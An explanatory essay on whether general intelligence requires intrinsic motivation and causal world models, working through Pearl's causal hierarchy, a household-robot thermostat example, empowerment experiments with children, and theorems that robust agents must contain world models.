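# Intrinsic motivation and causal world models as routes to general intelligence

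## The argument and the three approaches it compares

In artificial intelligence research, intrinsic motivation is a drive that a system computes from its own knowledge, its control over its surroundings or its internal state, rather than from success at an assigned task. A causal world model lets a system predict what would happen if someone changed something in the world, rather than what usually happens next. Some researchers hold that no machine will reach general intelligence without both. They usually use children as their example. A toddler with a new toy may handle it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop and imagine what else the toy could do, and nobody schedules the switches between these ways of learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that in current AI systems, engineers choose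 the data, the objective and the order of training.

Two other approaches compete with this one. The first uses external reward. The machine acts, receives a score for success at a task that someone else chose, and improves. The second trains the machine on recorded text, images or video, then adds training by reward, which is how companies build today's large language models.

### Agents, rewards and recordings

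Take a household robot whose owner wants the kitchen kept tidy. The robot is an agent, a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that change it. The environment is the flat, including its furniture, its people and its physics. The robot sees only part of this (its camera cannot look inside a closed fridge), so it has to rely on the history of what it has observed and done so far. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from that history. Zhihui Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the rule as

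$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

which means that the action $a_t$ at time $t$ comes from a probability distribution $\pi$ that depends on the history $h_t$ and the task $g$.

If the owner gives the robot one point for every evening the worktop is clear, that point is an external reward. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. Nobody tells the program which actions to take, so it has to discover by trying which ones bring reward, as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* explains in its account of a lecture by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field.

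Which agent does best "over time" depends on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two imaginary agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round and sticks to it. The second spends 80 rounds trying things out, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. The robot faces the same trade-off when it opens every cupboard in the kitchen, because it gives up points this week and may or may not earn more later.

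Reinforcement learning does not require an explicit model of the kitchen. In model-free learning, the robot adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward to expect in each situation, directly from what happened. After breaking enough glasses, it learns to carry them slowly. In model-based learning, the robot also learns to predict what its actions lead to, so it can check the likely result of an action before moving an arm and avoid some of those breakages. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since a policy that works well may contain knowledge of the environment even without a separate model.

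The idea of such a predictor is older than the field. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tentatively traces it to Kenneth Craik's book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik imagined an organism that carries in its head a small-scale model of the outside world and its own possible actions. It could use the model to try out alternatives, choose the best one, prepare for situations before they arose and draw on past events to deal with new ones. In an emergency it would be safer than an organism that could only react.

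Craik's mention of the organism's own actions does a lot of work. A network that has processed a million hours of kitchen video may predict the next frame very well and still offer no way to ask what would happen if the robot pulled out the bottom plate. Zhihui Zhu notes that predictors of this kind average over whatever the people in the recordings tended to do, which limits their use for planning. A world model, in the sense the argument needs, is anything inside an agent from which one can predict the results of its possible actions. (Many researchers use the term more loosely, for any learned representation of how an environment is built or how it changes.)

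Trial and error in a real kitchen is slow and breaks things, and the robot often cannot retry from the same starting position. Pretraining avoids much of this. Engineers first train a large network to predict recorded data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video, then adapt it to acting. The household robot might start from a network that has learned from captioned pictures what a kettle looks like. Engineers could then train it to imitate recordings of people steering a robot arm. Imitation has two known weaknesses. Small errors lead the robot into situations that the recordings do not cover, and nothing in the method trains it to do better than the people it copies. Later reinforcement learning does train it to do better, provided someone can specify what counts as success.

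### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether any of these approaches leads to general intelligence depends on what the term means, and there are two serious candidates.

Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions and drew out a common core: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They then made this exact. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

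$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. The sum includes every environment whose total reward is bounded in this way and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, but the definition is clear.

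The definition is also stated in terms of external reward. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent but decided against it because it would tie each agent to a single goal. A curious robot therefore scores well on their measure only to the extent that its curiosity leads to external reward.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task without making it any better at a new one. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account how far those tasks are from anything it has met. He argues that this range should be the human one, and that human minds, like human bodies, are specialised. People find near-optimal solutions to small shortest-route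 puzzles, for example, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. Chollet openly disagrees here with Legg and Hutter, who want a single scale for all possible minds. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which presents a benchmark of games without instructions, summarises the idea in a standard for machines, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

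The two views agree more in their informal reasoning than in their formulas. Legg and Hutter consider whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They argue that solving a hard problem at once is mostly a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually may take nothing more than trying everything, so what matters is how fast the agent learns. But their formula takes the policy as given, regardless of how the agent acquired it, so years of prior training don't lower the agent's score.

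Suppose one robot was pretrained on recordings from a hundred thousand homes and can do four hundred chores on the day it arrives. Another can do only five, but learns to use an unfamiliar coffee machine in about as many button presses as a house guest would need. The pretrained robot ranks higher under the first definition if its four hundred chores represent a wide enough range of environments, while the other robot ranks higher under the second.

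The choice of definition affects the verdict on the whole argument, because much of what its supporters claim is that curiosity and acting on the world let a system learn with less practice. Under the first definition, this is only a convenience, since a system that needs a million times more practice still counts as generally intelligent. Under the second, learning from limited practice is part of what "general" means, so anything that reduces practice enough can be necessary rather than just very helpful. But the second definition also requires deciding how to count a pretrained network's training text. It could count as an enormous amount of practice, or as the equivalent of the assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that Chollet says people are born with. Chollet would not give the same test to systems that start with far more knowledge than people do.

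### The four premises

In its strict form the argument has four premises.

1. An agent gains causal knowledge only by acting on the world.
2. General competence requires causal knowledge.
3. Informative action needs a drive generated inside the agent.
4. Systems trained on external reward or on recorded data lack either the causal knowledge or the drive.

If all four hold, general intelligence needs a causal world model and an intrinsic motivation, and the two rival approaches will fall short.

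The kitchen example shows how the steps connect. In the owner's recordings, all made on winter mornings, the ceiling light comes on a few minutes before the kettle boils. A robot that has only watched can learn that the light predicts hot water, but relying on the light will fail when somebody wants tea at noon. The robot finds out that the light does not *cause* hot water by switching it on with the kettle off. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Since the owner doesn't reward the robot for flipping the switch, it needs an internal motive to run the experiment.

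The literature tends to support weaker versions of the separate premises. Dupoux and colleagues write that systems which learn purely from observation "struggle" to tell correlation from causation, not that they never can. They add that such systems have no built-in way to decide what data to acquire next, which an inner drive would provide. The best support for the second premise is a mathematical proof by Richens and Everitt, cited in *General agents contain world models* (2025), that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. On the third premise, Lange (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, calls combining explicitly causal world models with curiosity a promising area of research, but does not call it a requirement.

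*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues for the fourth premise more bluntly. It asks whether a household robot would ignore a crying baby because nobody had trained it to respond to one, throw away a hundred-dollar bill that had fallen on the floor, or hand sharp scissors to a small child who asked for them. It concludes that a general agent must generate its own tasks from a system of values, and that the language models of the time could not. These cases count more clearly against a robot with one narrow reward than against one with a pretrained network, since there is plenty of text about babies and banknotes. The robot must also care about the right things, and curiosity alone would not make it do so. Some versions of the argument therefore rely on a built-in value, a cost or value function fixed in the agent's design from which it derives its own goals.

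Yann LeCun holds roughly this conclusion. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024) summarises the 2022 position paper in which he calls for machines that have a predictive world model and act on intrinsic objectives instead of external rewards. Song-Chun Zhu also holds it, and *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, describes agents whose values drive them to acquire skills. David Silver and Richard Sutton reject the conclusion because they expect reward from the environment to be enough, though they agree that machines must learn from their own interactions. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Amii, 2025) outlines their "era of experience". Supporters of the scaling hypothesis also reject the conclusion, since they expect larger models, more data and more computation, perhaps with some design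 refinements, to approach general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes and disputes this view.

Each premise can fail without the others, with different consequences for the argument. Premise 1 fails if recordings of other people's interventions carry enough causal knowledge (a cookbook, for example, is full of statements about what happens when you do something). Pretraining would then be a possible route again, even if the other premises hold. Premise 3 fails if external reward, an owner's requests or random behavior lead to informative actions well enough. In that case, a causal model would still be necessary, but an inner drive would not. The argument would be weakened most if premise 2 failed, because causal knowledge would then be one useful thing among many.

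Unlike the earlier premises, premise 4 concerns actual systems, so its truth can change over time. It is also a weaker objection to reward-driven learning than it first appears. A robot that learns by reinforcement constantly intervenes on its kitchen, so by the standard of premise 1 it has access to causal knowledge. The only thing it lacks by definition is the inner drive, which is a defect only if premise 3 is true.

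Few current systems use only one approach. Large language models are trained first to predict recorded text and then with reinforcement learning. Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system, learns a world model and uses it to pursue external reward. Keller and colleagues added 24 different intrinsic motivations to Dreamer, which steer its exploration while a separate component learns from task reward. Researchers have also begun to try general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude as robot controllers, according to Zhihui Zhu, who sees promise in broad pretraining that later interaction grounds and corrects. Dupoux and colleagues object that engineers decide in advance how current systems combine the approaches, whereas an animal switches between watching, acting and planning based on its own signals. Combining approaches also complicates the evidence, because the success of a system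 that uses recorded data, external reward and curiosity does not show which of them were necessary.

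## What makes a world model causal, and whether it can be learned by watching

A robot that has watched a hundred winter mornings can predict hot water from the ceiling light without knowing how to make tea at noon. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the standard mathematics of causation, described exactly what such a robot is missing. Whether Premise 1 is true, that an agent gains causal knowledge only by acting on the world, depends on his account.

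### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose the robot's flat has a thermostat inside a wall, where the camera cannot see it. The thermostat is on half the time. A fan and a lamp both follow it, each matching its state with probability 0.95, independently of the other. No wire connects the fan and the lamp.

A structural causal model describes a system like this as a set of mechanisms. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition. The model lists the variables inside the system and the background influences outside it. It has one function for each inside variable, which fixes that variable's value from its direct causes and the background influences, and it has a probability distribution over the background influences. For the flat, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the functions are

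$$T = U_T, \qquad F = T \oplus U_F, \qquad L = T \oplus U_L$$

where $T$ is the thermostat, $F$ the fan and $L$ the lamp. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the value flips if the second term is 1. $U_T$ is 1 half the time, while $U_F$ and $U_L$ stand for malfunctions and are 1 with probability 0.05. Unlike ordinary equations, these run in one direction only. The thermostat sets the lamp, and unscrewing the lamp does nothing to the thermostat.

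Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. The lowest is association, or what seeing one variable tells an observer about another. If the robot sees the fan running, the thermostat is on with probability 0.95, so

$$P(L{=}1 \mid F{=}1) = 0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

The next level is intervention. Pearl writes $do(F{=}1)$ for switching the fan on by hand. In the model, this means crossing out the fan's equation, writing $F = 1$ in its place and leaving the other equations alone. The running fan now carries no information about the thermostat, which is still on half the time, so

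$$P(L{=}1 \mid do(F{=}1)) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

A robot that relied on the first number to get the lamp on would switch on the fan, and the lamp would be on exactly as often as if the robot had done nothing.

The third level is the counterfactual, which asks how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. Say the fan and the lamp are both on. Would the lamp have been on if someone had switched the fan off? Lange describes the usual method, which is to infer the hidden influences from what actually happened, then run the altered model with those influences held fixed. The lamp would certainly still have been on, because neither the thermostat nor the lamp's malfunctions depend on the fan.

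Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* restricts the third level to models with structural equations, or with properties of such models. Lange finds this misleading, because any causal model with unobserved terms can go through the same steps. In the flat, a model that inferred the thermostat's state but resampled the lamp's malfunctions would answer 0.948 instead of 1. The answer depends on whether "all else being equal" includes the lamp's malfunctions.

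Premise 1 mostly concerns the second level, because that is the one an agent needs for planning. A world model is causal here if its predictions about the agent's actions are correct answers to $do$ questions. It doesn't need to contain a graph with arrows. Lange counts any model that keeps interventions apart from observations as causal, and gives the example of a ring of standing dominoes, which people find easy to think about but no single graph of the usual kind fits well. Each domino can knock over either neighbour, so the direction of cause and effect depends on which domino somebody pushes and which way.

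### When an ordinary predictor is already causal

Most learned world models have no graph inside them. They are transition models, which estimate from experience how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This is a level-one quantity, but the agent wants to use it as the level-two quantity $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a_t))$. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, work out when the two are equal. The central lemma is that if $X$ includes all the direct causes of the action $A$, then

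$$P(Y \mid X, A{=}a) = P(Y \mid X, do(A{=}a))$$

A misleading association between an action and a later outcome has to pass through something that influenced the action. Once the model takes all of those influences into account, only the effect of the action itself remains. (Time order rules out the reverse possibility, that the outcome caused the action.)

An agent that learns from its own actions is usually in this position, because it has access to whatever it based those actions on. If the robot presses the fan's switch at moments its own program picks, the lamp will be on after about half of the presses. The simplest possible transition model then gives the right answer, 0.5, even though the robot doesn't know that thermostats exist.

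Learning from somebody else's actions is riskier. Schulte and Poupart give the example of an athlete whose decision to shoot depends partly on an injury that the coach doesn't know about. The injury affects both the decision and the chance of scoring, so it is a hidden common cause, or confounder. If injured players tend to pass, the coach mostly sees healthy players shoot and will overestimate an injured player's chance of scoring. The problem disappears if the learner and the actor see the same things. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first trained on recorded games by Go masters, and this avoided the confounding problem because the program could see the whole board, as the masters could.

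A hidden common cause can make the worse of two treatments look better. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Younger patients are more likely to recover whichever treatment they get, but treatment 0 is better at every age where the choice makes a difference. In one numerical example, treatment 0 would cure 40% of all patients and treatment 1 would cure 30%. Someone who has only the clinic's records, without the patients' ages, sees a recovery rate of 0% under treatment 0 and 37.5% under treatment 1, and picks the worse treatment. More records from the same clinic would only make that person more confident in the wrong choice.

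The lemma also poses a problem for agents that learn from their own experience. Suppose the robot switches on the fan whenever it has heard the thermostat click within the last minute, but its world model only receives the current camera image. The click is then a hidden common cause in the robot's own data. If a policy uses a long memory, either the world model needs access to the same memory or the policy's actions need some deliberate randomness.

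### Three causal models for one set of observations

Suppose the robot never touches a switch. It records the fan and the lamp for a year and finds that each is on half the time and that they are in the same state 90.5% of the time. The hidden thermostat would explain this, but so would a wire from the fan to the lamp, or from the lamp to the fan, that works 90.5% of the time. All three models predict the same recordings and differ only in their predictions of what would happen if someone used the switches.

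| Causal model | Lamp on, having seen the fan on | Lamp on, after switching the fan on | Fan on, after switching the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden thermostat drives both | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fan drives lamp | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.5 |
| Lamp drives fan | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.905 |

Switching the fan on a few dozen times would confirm or rule out the second model, but to tell the first from the third, the robot has to use the lamp's switch. So acting helps only if the agent performs the right action, which is why the inner drive in premise 3 matters.

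The problem in the flat example is general. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about the three levels. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it, for almost all structural causal models, observations do not determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense that exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare among all possible models. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the missing knowledge. In one family of systems with $n$ variables, unlimited observation still leaves a gap of the order of $n^2$ bits, which grows roughly with the number of pairs of variables that could be causally linked.

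These results are the best support for premise 1. *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2023) states the premise in its strongest form. Mitchell, a neuroscientist, argues that if X regularly precedes Y, the only way to know that X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. He concludes that general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data.

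But the theorem is about observations alone. It shows that some questions about interventions can't be answered from such data, not that none can. It also concerns only data from a system that nobody disturbed, whereas data that the learner did not produce can come from a system that someone else disturbed.

### What a watcher can still learn

Observation alone can still provide some causal information. If the fan always starts a few seconds before the lamp, the lamp cannot be driving the fan, although the hidden thermostat could still be driving both. With three or more variables, the pattern of dependence can also reveal the direction of a causal arrow. Suppose a kettle and a toaster sometimes blow the same fuse. Their use is unrelated in general, but once the fuse has blown, learning that the kettle was off makes it more likely that the toaster was on. This pattern distinguishes two causes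 of one effect from two effects of one cause. Algorithms that search for such patterns can narrow the possibilities to a set of graphs that imply the same independences, if the data meet certain assumptions, often including the absence of hidden common causes. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) points out that the randomness in a system sometimes narrows the set further.

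Knowing the structure in advance helps much more. Imagine that the robot can see the thermostat after all, and somebody has told it that the thermostat may affect both devices and that nothing else does. It can then calculate the effect of an intervention that it has never seen:

$$P(L{=}1 \mid do(F{=}1)) = \sum_t P(L{=}1 \mid F{=}1, T{=}t)\,P(T{=}t) = 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The robot can estimate every term on the right by watching. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives general procedures for determining which causal questions can be answered this way when the graph is known. However, the only informative observations are those in which the fan runs while the thermostat is off, and these make up one in forty. The robot has to make about 400 observations to collect ten of them, while pressing a switch ten times takes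 a minute. It also needs to have the graph before it can use this method.

Natural experiments also let an observer learn about causes without intervening. If the fan's fuse sometimes blows for reasons unrelated to the heating, each failure is equivalent to the intervention $do(F{=}0)$. Economists rely heavily on such accidents. Lange cites methods such as regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off, for example students who barely passed or barely failed an entrance exam. The analyst needs to know that the accident was unrelated to the outcome, which is again causal knowledge, though often modest.

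The exception that matters most for premise 1 is a record of someone else's intervention. A video of the owner flipping the fan's switch at random moments contains the same information as the robot's own presses. Very young children learn this way. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Meltzoff and colleagues in which two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car against two blocks, only one of which made a light go on. When asked to make the light come on, the children pushed the car against the correct block. When the car had moved on its own, the children still looked towards the light in anticipation, so they had apparently learned the association, but they did not push the car. Children do not infer what to do from correlations alone until around age four.

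Records of this kind can mislead a learner because the person in the video may have acted on something the camera missed, as with the injured athlete. People also sometimes choose their actions with the learner in mind. Lange mentions parents who let their children win at games, which may give the children a wrong idea of how good their moves were.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

A learner who reads about other people's experiments might learn how to run experiments, which is more useful than learning the results. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They compare it to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments and then going into the laboratory.

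In their basic argument, an expert faces a new causal system in every episode. The expert first intervenes on each variable in turn, then uses the results to reach a goal. The interventions follow a fixed routine, so they are easy to copy. Once a learner has carried out the routine on an unfamiliar system, it has all the information it needs to act well, and it could in principle have learned by imitation how to use that information.

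Lampinen and colleagues built systems of five variables, A to E, and drew new causal links and strengths for every episode. The agent trained only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. D never influenced E in the training systems, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was on the strongest path to E, and the agent could choose its own actions. It experimented, found the link that had never occurred in training, and achieved close to the best possible reward when its task was to make E as large as possible. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value of E or relying on correlations.

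A harder version had ten variables, and a cue indicated which five mattered. The recorded expert experimented only on those five. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even with combinations of variables it had never seen anyone experiment on.

Written explanations added something that the recordings lacked. In another set of training episodes, the rewarding object was always unique in its colour, its shape and its texture at once, so no amount of data could show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape went on to choose by shape when the features came apart, and likewise for texture. An explanation can therefore supply a causal fact that the observations leave open. (A language model, trained only to predict text, could also apply an experimental strategy to a new feature after four worked examples,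 but only if these included explanations or reasoning.)

This is strong evidence that passive training can teach more than correlations, but weaker evidence that an agent can do without acting. The agent learned a method from recordings, but it learned the facts about each new system by intervening, and follow-up experiments confirmed that observing at test time was not enough. The set-up was also favourable, because the systems were small and the expert based its decisions on measurements that the learner could see too. Imitation data is safe under this second condition, by Schulte and Poupart's lemma, but a human expert often knows things that are not recorded. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies.

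One reason for this expectation is that acting lets an agent find and correct errors in its world model, a benefit that has little to do with causal information. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) separates the two by comparing three agents. The first acts and learns from its own data, the second learns from the complete recording of the first, and the third receives that recording in the original order, so it differs from the first only in its random starting weights. All three learn from interventions, but only the first can try a plan that its world model wrongly predicts will succeed, see it fail and correct the model. An agent may need to act to make such corrections even if its recordings contain enough information to answer every causal question in principle.

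### Control and causal learning in people

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley and a co-author of the study by Yiu and colleagues, has proposed a tighter connection between acting and causal knowledge, based on empowerment. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. It requires both variety and control. A dimmer that sets a lamp to any of eight levels gives its user more empowerment than a plain switch, while a dial that picks a brightness at random gives none. Yiu and colleagues argue that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that gaining empowerment leaves the agent with a more accurate causal model, if only an implicit one.

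Observations of infants make the idea attractive. When researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to the foot of a three-month-old, the baby kicked to move the mobile. In similar studies, babies kept producing an effect even when they no longer looked at it, except for a quick glance to check that it had worked. They also smiled more at effects they controlled than at the same effects occurring at random. A more recent experiment found that infants alternate between kicking and lying still, as a good experimenter would, even though this makes the mobile move less.

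To test the idea more systematically, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned stars into other stars. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine always produced stars of the same size, another produced stars that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced large, medium and small stars at random. The participants then had to make things they had not seen the machines make, including an extra-small star (using a new, smaller slot on each machine), hats of various sizes, and bright or dim light bulbs.

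For the extra small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the machine whose slots controlled size, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Both groups also applied the pattern to the hats, where children picked a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%, and they carried it over from size to brightness. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each of two machines controlled one feature while the other feature varied at random. When asked to choose a machine for making things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the one that controlled size.

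So children from the age of five can tell control from mere variety and use the difference to plan. It is less clear whether they *want* control, because the tasks asked for particular objects, and someone who needs a small hat has reason to pick the controllable machine even without an inner drive for control. Participants were also asked which machine they would keep to play with, which is more telling. Adults preferred the machine with both control and variety (59%), but only 31% of the children chose it, and their choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for the tasks.

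A detail in the first study also counts against premise 1. During the learning phase, participants watched a narrator drop 27 stars into the slots and worked out the causal structure from that, without operating the machines themselves.

In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik (2025) looked at whether people who explore in a more empowering way learn more about causes. They scored adults' exploration on empowerment, information gain (roughly, how much someone can expect to learn from an action) and entropy (how evenly someone spreads their choices over the options).

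In the first experiment, participants had up to ten minutes to combine objects such as coloured flowers and crystals in a virtual pot and discover a hidden rule about which pairs produced something new. They then answered twelve questions about new combinations. Of the three measures, only empowerment predicted their accuracy. The odds of a correct answer were 1.41 times as high for each additional standard deviation of empowerment, which would take a typical participant from about 75% correct to 81%. But with about 40 participants, the three measures together gave only a marginally significant improvement over a model without them (p = 0.084).

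In the second, more structured experiment, another 40 adults each played 18 games in which they built objects from features and tested them on a detector. The detector went off 80% of the time if all the relevant features were right and 20% of the time otherwise. This time both empowerment and information gain predicted who identified the right features, with odds ratios of 2.10 and 1.66, but entropy again did not.

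The contrast between the experiments is hard to interpret because Dai and Gopnik calculated information gain differently in each. In the first, it measured novelty, based on how often a participant had already tried something. In the second, it was the expected reduction in uncertainty about the rule, which is much closer to what a scientist would want from a test. Information gain may therefore have failed in the first experiment because it was measured as novelty. The results are also correlational, and skill at finding rules could be a hidden common cause of both choosing better tests and answering more questions correctly. Finally, participants were told to find the rule and could earn a bonus, so these experiments do not isolate an intrinsic drive.

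The flat with the thermostat is a counterexample to the strict claim that causal learning and empowerment necessarily increase each other. A robot with a switch for the fan and a switch for the lamp can produce all four combinations of on and off. Its empowerment over the two devices is therefore 2 bits, the maximum, even if it never learns why the fan and lamp usually go on together. If it later discovers the thermostat, its causal model improves, but its control over the fan and lamp stays the same. A longer arm would increase the robot's empowerment even if it learned nothing.

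A defender could reply that the thermostat also controls the temperature, so discovering it gives the robot more control over the flat as a whole. That is fair, and it seems right to make the weaker claim that learning how to influence something and gaining control over it often go together. But much causal knowledge concerns things that nobody can influence. Yiu and colleagues give the example of the moon and the tides, and say that in such cases the intervention need only be conceivable. An agent that cared only about its actual control would have little reason to study the moon and the tides, except where they affected something it could control, such as when to launch a boat. Yiu and colleagues also concede that existing mathematics does not fully capture the link they propose, and call for a formal bridge between the two theories.

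### Machines that are curious about causes

An alternative is to reward an agent directly for learning about causes. Annabi (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Causal World Models*, proposed a world model that stores, for every pair of variables, the probability that one affects the other. To choose what to do, the agent samples several causal graphs that fit its current beliefs, imagines courses of action under each, and prefers those for which the graphs predict different outcomes. Annabi tried two versions of the reward, one based on how much the agent's beliefs about causes would change and the other on how little uncertainty would remain.

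The test used a small grid where the agent turned green when it entered a healing area, and being green improved its health. Annabi added health as a new variable after the agent had learned the rules for movement and colour from random moves. With either curiosity reward, the agent discovered the link from colour to health in about ten episodes, averaged over 100 runs. In a grid this small, an agent that moved at random also discovered the link, but more slowly, because it rarely entered the healing area.

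The set-up also helped the agent a lot. The agent could see everything, and its input was already divided into meaningful variables such as position, colour and health, which a household robot would have to extract from a camera image. Acting also doesn't settle every question, because an agent can intervene only on what it can reach. Annabi notes that several causal structures may therefore remain possible. For example, the agent in the grid could turn green only in the healing area.

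A later paper, *Incentivizing Exploration With Causal Curiosity as Intrinsic Motivation* (Aoun Durand, Joffily and Khamassi, 2024), found a smaller benefit. It rewarded an agent whenever the agent's causal graph changed, and compared it at blackjack with an agent using Q-learning, a standard model-free method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The curious agent lost about 0.14 units per game on average and the Q-learning agent about 0.16, and by the end of training they performed about equally well. This fits Schulte and Poupart's analysis. Both agents learn from their own play, and no hidden factor influences both their decisions and the cards, so ordinary reward estimates are already causal. An explicit causal model should help more where an agent has to combine its own experience with recordings of others, or cope with a change in the rules, but this experiment didn't test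 either condition.

### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 is false as a statement about the learner. Two-year-olds learned how to switch on a light by watching a hand, older children worked out the star machines by watching a narrator, and Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment by imitation. Mitchell is right that somebody, though not necessarily the agent, has to prevent X and see whether Y still happens, at least when neither an accident nor prior knowledge of the structure shows whether X causes Y.

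The claim that survives is that passive recordings of an undisturbed system, in any quantity, generally do not determine what interventions would do. Learning that also requires an intervention, a natural experiment or an assumption about the system's structure. Human writing and video contain a great deal of all three. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about scientific articles, where data from an experiment are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. Lange likewise considers a trusted teacher's description as useful as direct experience. Premise 1 therefore does not rule out that pretraining on such material could give a system broad causal knowledge.

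The premise is much stronger for facts that nobody has recorded, such as how the previous tenant wired this particular flat. General knowledge helps even there. In one of Lange's examples, a person who knows that fire burns and that stoves get hot doesn't need to touch the stove. Analogy can suggest that a switch near the door probably works the ceiling light, but it can't establish which of three unmarked switches works the fan. The robot has to try them unless someone else does. Chollet defines general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new tasks, so a system that can never act would do badly by that definition wherever a new task depends on facts of this kind. A pretrained system that can act when it needs to would not have this problem.

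## Proofs that capable agents must contain a world model

A system can get causal knowledge from its own actions, other people's actions or a textbook. According to Premise 2, general competence requires this knowledge, but a machine might conceivably do everything well by other means, such as an enormous collection of habits. Since 2024, several researchers have tried to settle the question with theorems. They assume only that an agent performs well, then prove that an observer could work out from the agent's choices how its environment behaves.

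An older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), shows little about what a capable agent knows, despite its reputation for having settled whether such an agent must contain a world model. People often summarise it as "every good controller of a system must contain a model of it", but even a policy that does the same thing in every state would count as a "model" under the theorem.

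### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start with an agent that adapts to interventions on variables in its environment, such as fixing a variable at a value, shifting it by a set amount or adding noise to it. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise in the changed environment. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below that of the best possible policy for that environment. The agent counts as adapting if its regret stays low after every such intervention.

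Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unusual treatment, which cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't prescribe at random to see what happens, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the general intuition. An agent that keeps its score high no matter what someone disturbs must know how the score depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on.

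The proof makes this exact by looking for the point where the agent's decision flips. The flat with the fan, the lamp and the hidden thermostat allows a small version. The owner is reading by the lamp, and the robot, in another room, has to decide whether to bring a torch. It earns a point for bringing the torch when the lamp is off, or for not bringing it when the lamp is on. An observer tells the robot that somebody will disable the lamp with probability $q$ and will otherwise switch on the fan. The chance that the lamp is on is then

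$$(1-q)\,P(L{=}1 \mid do(F{=}1))$$

and the robot should bring the torch once this falls below 0.5. If the fan drives the lamp, the second factor is 0.905, and a competent robot starts bringing the torch when $q$ passes about 0.45. If the hidden thermostat drives both, the factor is 0.5, and the robot should bring the torch for any $q$ above zero. The observer can therefore work out the effect of the fan on the lamp from a series of yes-or-no decisions about a torch.

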